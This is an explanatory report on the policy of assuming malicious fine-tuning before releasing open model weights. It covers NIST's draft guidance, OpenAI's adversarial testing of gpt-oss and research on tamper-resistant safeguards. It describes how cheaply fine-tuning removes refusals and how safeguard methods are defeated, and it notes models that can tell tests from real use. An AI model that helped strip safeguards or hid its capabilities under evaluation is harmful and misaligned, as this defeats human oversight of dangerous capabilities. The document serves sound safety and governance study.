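# Assuming malicious fine-tuning when deciding whether to release open model weights

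## The assumption and its place in NIST's draft guidance

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers and some fairly standard software that runs them. The numbers are called parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). Some developers instead publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Weights published this way are called open weights.

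People usually change a model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Companies fine-tune models to handle their own paperwork or write in a house style, and researchers do it routinely. Someone who wants help with malware or a pathogen can use the same procedure. Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model useful for harm, by removing its refusals, adding harmful skills, or both.

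The assumption of malicious fine-tuning is a rule for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The developer assumes that somebody will modify the model with hostile intent, and judges the release by what the modified model could do. How reliably the original model refuses harmful requests then matters much less.

The closest thing to an official American statement of the rule is in draft guidance on misuse that seems never to have been finalized. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published it as NIST AI 800-1. The institute was then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was followed six months later by a much longer draft with the same title (2025).

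### Why the shipped model is the wrong thing to test

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse. Some are built into the weights, as when the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data or trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Others operate around the model, such as filters that block suspicious questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research group GovAI, makes the same distinction between "model-level" and "deployment-level" measures. On a hosted service, the two kinds back each other up, so if a prompt gets past the refusals, a filter may still catch the answer.

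A developer can roll back or shut down a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't do the same to copies of published weights on other people's machines. In both drafts, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling a model back, or for stopping people from sharing and modifying it, are "severely limited".

Downloaded weights also don't include the safeguards around the model. A filter is a separate program on the developer's server, and a person who runs the weights at home has no reason to install one. This matters more now than it did a few years ago. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A downloaded copy would lack any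 of those safeguards that run on a server.

That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, and the classic evidence on how well refusals hold up comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models that had been through extensive safety training, OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each training example consisted of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the attacker wants. Fine-tuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes those answers most probable:

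$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the answers in the examples comply with harmful requests. To see how far the damage spread, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. The attack on Llama 2 used at most 100 examples, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of data points. A second attack used ten hand-written examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic and only taught the model to put obedience first. It also largely removed both models' refusals. Even fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets reduced refusals somewhat.

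The twenty cents was the price of fine-tuning the closed model, which OpenAI did on its own servers, where it could at least inspect the data that customers uploaded. No such check exists for a downloaded model. Both models are long obsolete, but the experiment's lesson seems to have lasted. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute still described safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle", because models trained to refuse will often comply when an adversary rewords the request.

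One might hope that fine-tuning is at least a skilled job that most would-be attackers can't do. But only one of them has to. Whoever produces a modified copy can upload it, and everybody after that simply downloads a model that doesn't refuse. So the skill that matters is that of the best modifier who is willing to share, and the average attacker's skill matters very little. (A government that keeps its modified copy to itself is a different case, since it adds to the danger from that government only.)

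If this argument is right, a developer who releases weights is in effect releasing every model that other people can make from them, and should assess the most harmful one. The step about refusals is the most open to challenge because it is an empirical claim about current training methods. It would fail if somebody found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and both NIST drafts list training meant to produce such safeguards among the measures a developer might try.

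### Removing refusals and adding skill

Taking away refusals and teaching new skills are both malicious fine-tuning, but they differ in what they cost and in what they reveal.

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do. A model that refuses every question about growing viruses will score zero on a virology test, however much virology it has learned. Qi and colleagues studied only the removal of refusals. Their attacks aimed to make the model comply, and the scoring measured whether it complied in a harmful way. The experiment was not designed to test whether the answers would have brought anyone closer to a working weapon.

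Adding skill to a model takes more than removing its refusals. The attacker needs suitable data, computing power, and enough knowledge of the subject to tell good training material from bad. This matters most when a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, because removing the refusals then reveals little and the attacker has to train the model on the missing biology. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists this among the limits of filtering, since a malicious actor who has stolen the weights can fine-tune on the excluded material. If the weights are open, the actor can do the same without stealing them. The appendix also lists fine-tuning on private datasets among the abilities to consider when assessing a threat actor.

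This side also seems to be becoming more important. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers built those techniques for benign purposes, but at least some will also work on a downloaded model.

### The worst case as a formula

Some notation helps to keep the pieces apart. Let $\theta$ be the weights as shipped, $m$ a modification, so that $m(\theta)$ is the modified model, and $C$ a score for how useful a model is for some particular harmful task. Let $B$ be the attacker's budget, counting money, computing power, data, expertise and time. Then the worst-case capability is

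$$C^* = \max_{m:\ \mathrm{cost}(m) \le B} C(m(\theta))$$

and an estimate of it is a worst-case assessment. The baseline $C_0$ is what an attacker could already do with existing models, tools and information. What the release adds is the marginal capability, $C^* - C_0$.

Leaving the model alone counts as a modification that requires no resources, so $C^*$ can never be lower than the shipped model's score, though it can be much higher. No test measures $C^*$ directly. Testers try a finite number of modifications and keep the best result, so apart from measurement error they have a lower bound. Attackers have years and can use each other's methods. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A margin of safety is a buffer for the gap between what testers measured and what attackers may achieve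 later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they help a novice fix failed laboratory procedures, and that the best help already available scores 40. The developer has decided in advance to publish the new model's weights if it scores less than 10 points above that baseline. If it scores 10 to 25 points above, the developer will offer the model through an API first and reconsider in six months. If it scores more than 25 points above, the developer will keep the weights private.

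| Version tested (invented figures) | Score | Minus baseline of 40 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 5 | −35 | Publish the weights |
| Refusals removed | 52 | +12 | API first |
| After harmful training | 71 | +31 | Keep the weights private |

The weights and the developer's tolerance for risk are the same in every row. Only the choice of what to test differs, and it changes the decision from publishing the weights to withholding them. A developer who tested only the first version would publish in good conscience, because the model refuses almost everything.

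The table also shows that people can reasonably disagree about the budget and the baseline. If no plausible attacker could assemble the data for the harmful training, the last row lies outside $B$ and the correct score to use is 52. If existing tools already scored 65, even the worst version would add only 6 points, and the rule would allow publication. Assuming malicious fine-tuning therefore determines which score the baseline is subtracted from, but does not by itself require keeping weights closed.

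Risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse a model's capabilities, what else they would need, and who would stop them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines risk as a composite of the probability of a harm and its magnitude. The appendix on cyberattacks in its draft guidance gives a simple way to convert capability to risk. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's working time, the attacker can attempt 25% more attacks (1/0.8 = 1.25), so the marginal risk is a quarter of the baseline risk. The institute adds that real effects are unlikely to be this linear.

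### The draft of July 2024

Neither draft of NIST AI 800-1 explicitly states that developers should assume malicious fine-tuning. Readers have to infer the assumption from separate passages, which are not entirely consistent with each other.

The first is the definition of the models in scope, which the institute took from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition also covers such models when users receive them with technical safeguards, so a model that refuses harmful requests can still be in scope. The January draft has the same definition.

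Recommendation 6 of Practice 4.1 comes closer to the assumption than anything else in the July draft. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to assess what a threat actor could achieve with access to the weights and the ability to connect the model to other tools. Developers should test systems that are "reasonably optimized" for the task and, if attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, account explicitly for the uncertainty. In the notation above, this means estimating $C^*$ and acknowledging that the estimate may be low. But the recommendation does not mention fine-tuning, and a developer could read "reasonably optimized" as requiring only good prompts.

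Recommendation 8 of Practice 4.2 says that red teams, the groups a developer engages to attack its own model, should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the code and parameters themselves, and find the lowest level at which the attack succeeds. If the developer releases the weights publicly, everyone will have the highest level of access. Recommendation 2 of Practice 5.1 applies to the release decision and says that developers should identify what access a malicious actor could obtain under each proposed deployment. NIST notes that sharing weights can significantly limit the options for monitoring and responding to misuse.

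Under Practice 5.3, "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", developers should have a process for deciding whether to proceed with a deployment or to modify, delay or cancel it. They should also consider a margin of safety, because threat actors keep learning how to augment a model and get around its safeguards after release.

NIST states the reasoning most plainly in endnote 48, which is attached to a row in Appendix B's table of possible safeguards. The row concerns whether "the level of access to the model's weights is appropriate". NIST explains in the endnote that when a threat actor has the weights, a range of other safeguards become less effective, particularly those at the application level. It adds that developers should weigh limits on access against the benefits of access for innovation and research, including safety research. The same row cites the paper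 by Qi and colleagues, though for a narrower point, the danger of letting customers fine-tune a hosted model.

Together, these recommendations come close to the rule that a developer should estimate what attackers could do with the weights, allow for attackers who try harder than the testers, account for the loss of monitoring after release, and release only if the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a reconstruction, though, and a developer could follow most of the recommendations in good faith without ever training a harmful version of its own model.

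### What changed in January 2025

The second draft, from January, is firmer on testing. Recommendation 4 of Practice 4.1 now has developers maximise performance on the evaluation tasks by adjusting prompts and surrounding software, "fine-tuning the model, or other means". The July draft did not mention fine-tuning in this practice. Recommendation 5 still allows for attackers with greater resources. Oddly, the second draft drops the July draft's phrase about access to the weights from this practice.

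The guidance on red teams still includes access to the parameters, as recommendation 7 of Practice 4.2. A new recommendation 8 is to test the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. Testing without safeguards corresponds to the second row of the invented table. In the appendix on cyberattacks, NIST goes further and asks developers to estimate, based on evidence, how much a model's performance might improve after release. It concedes that evaluators cannot realistically recreate in a limited test what a whole community of attackers and defenders will work out later.

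NIST's July draft defined the margin of safety as the distance between the estimated risk and the most risk the organisation would tolerate, so a developer could satisfy it by staying well below its own limit. The January draft redefined it, in Practice 5.3, recommendation 4, as a buffer between the estimated risk and the actual risk. This buffer allows for error in the estimate, which is closer to what is needed given the gap between a test result and $C^*$.

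The wording on release is softer in the January text. Under the July text, developers were to increase access to a model, including by releasing its weights, "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". They are now to base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well these work. Practice 5.3 became "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments", and the option of cancelling a deployment was dropped, leaving only modifying or delaying it. The old condition survives less conspicuously in the documentation for the practice, which still includes the developer's grounds for judging the risk to be within its tolerance.

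NIST replaced the row in Appendix B about the appropriate level of access to weights, and removed endnote 48 with it. The new row, headed "Release the model in stages", suggests offering a model through an API to learn about its effects before making the weights available. The warning that publication is close to irreversible remains. This advice is sensible, but watching how customers use a hosted model, with refusals and filters in place, provides rather little evidence about what the same model will do after someone has retrained it.

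The largest change in principle concerns the baseline. The scope section of the January draft says that the guidance applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces (i.e., the marginal risk)". Practice 1.2 of the July draft already included comparing a model's help with the alternatives available to an attacker, such as other models and digital tools. That comparison, which is the subtraction of $C_0$ in the terms used above, was then one step in an impact assessment, but in the January draft it governs the whole document.

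NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The main updates it lists include emphasizing marginal risk and making the guidelines more useful to developers of open models. NIST credits feedback from more than 70 experts. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

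### After the comments closed

The institute published the second draft on January 15, 2025. Five days later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the draft's definition of the models it covers. The comment period ran until March 15, and in June the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-1, though the evidence is thin. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news item on the website of the company BABL AI, describes the draft as still active as of August 14, 2025. This is equally consistent with NIST working slowly on a final text and with NIST having stopped work without withdrawing the draft.

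In October 2026 NIST's centre, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, produced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. *Key Practices* deals with AI agents that take significant actions on their own initiative during training or testing. Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, which covers most of what people would do with a maliciously fine-tuned model. The 2025 draft remains the most detailed of these NIST texts on malicious fine-tuning, but it is voluntary and unfinished.

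The European Union has come closer to asking for the test outright. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the code lists fine-tuning as one way to do so. They also agree to make their safeguards robust against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. This is much the same testing as in the January draft, but more directly linked to the form of release. Signing is also voluntary, but developers can use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models it classes as posing systemic risk.

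## How developers test a modified model before releasing its weights

The most detailed public example of such testing comes from OpenAI. Before the company released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, a team there tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the attempt. The team thought it was not enough to report how often the released version of a model refused unsafe prompts, as developers of other open models had been doing.

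### The attacker OpenAI assumed

A worst-case assessment must specify the attacker's resources, and Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-resourced attacker. Their attacker knows machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. The attacker also has good software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and anyone who could would have little need of the release. OpenAI then acted as the attacker, using the training software behind its own reasoning models.

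OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems improving themselves. OpenAI left the third out of its tests of gpt-oss because the model was far from dangerous there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that. In each area, the relevant level is "High". A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats.

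### Refusals, then biology

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed about as high as before.

For biology, the developers added training in web search and on a mix of public and in-house biology exercises. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built extra training material for that task. They then compared the modified model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

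| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to look up, in multiple-choice form | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
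| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher, even before modification |

The free-response test shows most clearly why the modification matters. The shipped model scored zero because it refused every question, while human experts scored roughly 20%. By the end of the biology training, the model scored higher than the experts. It still scored below them at debugging protocols, despite the extra material. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

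Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser, according to Wallace and colleagues, so new biological skill accounts for a fairly small part. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in the original training, which might have kept important biology out of the model. But o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, did about as well on biology once the team had removed its refusals too. The team took this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by quickly putting the missing data back. This evidence is weak because the datasets were only halved, not removed, and the team acknowledges that restoring the filtered documents might help.

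### The cybersecurity training that hardly worked

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program or machine to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a browser, blocked websites that contained solutions, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. Its scores on that test rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, which require a longer chain of steps, and no model broke into any of them without hints.

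Removing refusals and letting the model browse the web had both helped in biology, but they did little for cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful runs, never added more than four percentage points.

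An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail in similar ways. It would be 1 if attempts were fully independent. On this curve the model would need about 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be acceptable to someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network can't fail hundreds of times.

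### From the scores to the decision

OpenAI used these numbers to judge whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High capability and whether releasing the model would advance the frontier of open models.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold in both areas, and the modified gpt-oss scored at or below o3 nearly everywhere, so it was presumably below High as well. This inference depends on the judgement about o3 being correct. In biology, the two models cannot have been far below the threshold, because OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025.

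OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but did not do the same to the other open models it used for comparison. It did use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) where those models refused, and it tested a Perplexity product, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see what a browser would add. Still, it was comparing the worst case of gpt-oss with something close to the default state of the others. Because a model's worst case is at least as dangerous as its default, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss would add to what open models could already do. For a developer deciding whether to release weights, overstating this is safer than understating it. In a more even comparison, using the released version of gpt-oss without a browser, OpenAI found that some other open model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

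If OpenAI's training fell short of what a good attacker could do, the score for gpt-oss was itself too low. That error would be in the other direction, and nobody knows which of the two is larger.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights partly for that reason. They also warned against relying on the comparison alone, because a series of releases could raise open models to the High level even if no single release looked like a large increase.

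### What the outside reviewers saw

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a modified version of o4-mini. OpenAI provided transcripts from that model because its only results at this stage were preliminary ones from applying the method to o4-mini. It asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

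METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. Whether a model counted as High could therefore depend heavily on that benchmark. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. METR's recommendations also led OpenAI to add the training material on faulty protocols and to state the attacker's resources more clearly. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight.

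OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for High. It replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. So an outsider can check that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the thresholds.

The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result. Someone else could use that model to cause harm, even if the start-up intended none. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve their account before publication. They removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's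 request, but they say their conclusions did not change.

### Lower bounds that people call upper bounds

If a capable team spends weeks trying to make a model better at hacking and fails, as OpenAI's did, the result shows only that this team couldn't do it in that time. Another team, or the same team with more time, might still make the model much better.

Write $T$ for the set of modifications that the testers tried. Their best result is only a lower bound on the worst case:

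$$\max_{m \in T} C(m(\theta)) \le C^*$$

Adding a failed attempt to $T$ doesn't change the left side or set an upper limit on the right. The failure is still evidence, and it is stronger when more skill and money went into the attempt. The reasons for the failure also matter. The modified gpt-oss often failed at hacking for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues mention that other researchers have improved performance by dividing the work among several cooperating agents, which they did not try.

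Several authors nevertheless call tests of this kind upper bounds. This can be right in a limited sense. Let $A$ be the set of modifications that real attackers will actually make. If the testers are better at the job than any attacker, then

$$\max_{m \in T} C(m(\theta)) \ge \max_{m \in A} C(m(\theta))$$

and the test result does cap what those attackers can achieve. Wallace and colleagues use the phrase this way when they point out that some of their datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have, so that their result helps to estimate an upper bound on the help a novice would get.

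The second inequality depends on the attackers, so no test of the model can establish it. It was plausible in August 2025, when few groups outside the leading companies could have matched OpenAI's training methods. It becomes less plausible each year because $A$ keeps growing, while $T$ was fixed on the day of the release.

### Other open releases

For a while gpt-oss seems to have been alone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They went through the documentation of the most-downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Among these were Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only OpenAI's documents mentioned tests of a tampered model.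 (The others may have run such tests without reporting them, as Casper and colleagues are careful to say.)

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified versions remained comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) confirms that the tests took place before the release.

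Thinking Machines' test appears less thorough than OpenAI's, or at least is reported in less detail. The company calls it a study of worst-case capabilities, but describes only removing refusals, not training the model in harmful skills. It publishes no scores for the modified versions, so readers can't check the comparison. Four outside organisations did test Inkling before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked specifically at weapons and cybersecurity.

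Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. It assumed that a potential malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, and said that it intended to explore the method in future. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead compares the model with three other open models and finds it no more capable in the risky areas. For instance, Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while gpt-oss solved 11.

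The assumption does not justify Meta's decision to skip fine-tuning. Most malicious users are surely not experts, but they can download a model that an expert has fine-tuned. Meta's results also suggest that fine-tuning would have been informative. Some models described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without actually solving it, and Meta suspected that safety training was the reason. It noticed this particularly in gpt-oss, which had never refused a cybersecurity task in OpenAI's tests. If Meta was right, safety training was limiting gpt-oss's performance in a way that a count of refusals misses. The four models might rank the same after retraining, but a small model is cheaper to retrain than a large one, and Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors that benchmark scores leave out.

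Meta's written policy has since become stricter. The Code World Model report is dated May 2026 but applies an earlier framework, even though the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* existed by April, when Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) linked to it. Under the second version, if Meta might release a model's weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous domains to "attempt to upper bound" its capabilities. For open releases, its safeguards must also hold against realistic adversaries, including people who can continue the model's training. Taken literally, this means Meta could release the weights of a model that reaches its "high" risk level only if the safeguards survived fine-tuning, and refusals mostly do not survive it.

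### A framework written for open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, jointly developed the framework. They designed it around open release, whereas most frameworks of this kind come from companies whose best models are closed.

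OpenAI assumed a single attacker, while Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers fine-tune with public tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

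Ordinary users can download models that more capable actors have modified, so a developer has to measure what the most capable actors could get out of the weights, even if it is worried about the least capable. The largest models offer some protection because few people can afford to run them, let alone retrain them. The full version of Inkling, for example, needs at least eight Nvidia B300 chips to run.

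Tse and colleagues also want the thresholds for danger to be lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers lose control of a model after releasing it. They give no numbers, but say developers should weigh the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and the range of possible attackers against society's ability to absorb the harm.

The lower threshold applies to the capability of the model as released, and it is lower partly because people can modify the model afterwards. If a developer has already measured the modified model, the score includes that risk, so the developer shouldn't count it twice by also lowering the threshold. The loss of monitoring and the larger number of attackers would still justify lowering the threshold somewhat.

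The assessment places the model in one of three zones. A model is in the green zone, and its developer may publish the weights, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or proceeds in stages, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering the model through an API first. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the only measures left in the framework are responses by the rest of society.

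Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's account of its own conduct, and it does not mention testing a fine-tuned version, which is necessary under the framework.

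Without such a test, developers learn little about modified versions from a staged release. Thinking Machines proposes an extra stage before the weights are published, in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. The developer can watch what they make and revoke access if necessary. The proposal is reasonable, though Thinking Machines has an interest in it because it sells such a service. The extra stage would reveal a good deal about careless modifications and about what skilled developers can achieve. It would probably reveal less about serious attackers, who have good reason to wait until they can download the weights.

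## Whether safeguards can be made to survive fine-tuning

A safeguard that survived hostile fine-tuning would lower the worst case $C^*$ and let developers publish some models they would otherwise have to keep private. Ordinary refusals don't survive it, so researchers have tried to make models resist the fine-tuning, to make them forget dangerous knowledge, and to keep that knowledge out of the training data.

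Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Researchers usually measure how laborious it is by the number of training steps it takes, where each step is one small change to the weights based on a batch of examples.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, a paper that both NIST drafts cite, wanted a model so awkward to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker might as well start from an untrained one. They measured the head start that a model gives to an attacker who has $n$ examples of the task:

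$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{f} P(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f} P(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n))$$

Here $D_n$ is the attacker's set of examples, $f$ is a fine-tuning method, and $P$ is performance on the harmful task after fine-tuning. The second term is the best result the attacker could get starting from a model with random weights. An ideal self-destructing model gives the attacker no head start, so $E_n \le 0$.

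The training uses two loops, one inside the other:

1. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the attacked copy does the harmful task. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would end in a worse result, while the model keeps its ordinary abilities.
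3. The developer repeats both loops many times with fresh simulated attacks.

Written as a single objective, with $S$ for the set of simulated attacks, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\lambda \cdot \underset{m \in S}{\text{average}}\ L_{\text{block}}(m(\theta)) + L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\Big]$$

The inner loop produces the attacked model $m(\theta)$. $L_{\text{block}}$ is low when that model performs badly on the harmful task, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when the unattacked model performs well on ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

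Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted it to recognise people's professions, but not their gender, from biographies. They first replaced the pronouns with "they", because with the pronouns left in, even an untrained model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Their test attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. The blocked model was about as hard to train to identify gender as a model with random weights, and it still recognised professions. An older method, meant to erase the information without rehearsing any attacks, made no visible difference.

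The experiment was very small, and Henderson and colleagues warned that developers might trust the mechanism too much. The developer also has to define the harm in advance and collect data on it, which for weapons means assembling a dataset that an attacker may lack.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, scaled the idea to Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the dangerous knowledge and then runs 750 rounds of the outer loop against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. The choice of $L_{\text{block}}$ mattered a great deal. When they maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker then recovered. TAR instead makes the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually impeded the simulated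 attacker throughout the attack.

They tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to weapons knowledge without being directly hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares their biosecurity results for TAR and RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge without training against simulated attacks.

| Version of Llama 3 | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after 26 attacks |
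|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR also resisted tampering well on average in chemistry and cybersecurity. But across the three areas it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, more than 60% of jailbreak attempts still succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

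### Running the same attacks again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) tested these claims for TAR and for RepNoise, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful questions. The team, which included several of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments on removing refusals, used the models that the methods' inventors had released and, at first, the inventors' own code.

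The original test of RepNoise used the attack data in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. In two of three settings, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as one with no safeguard. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best run of each attack brought the score above 60%.

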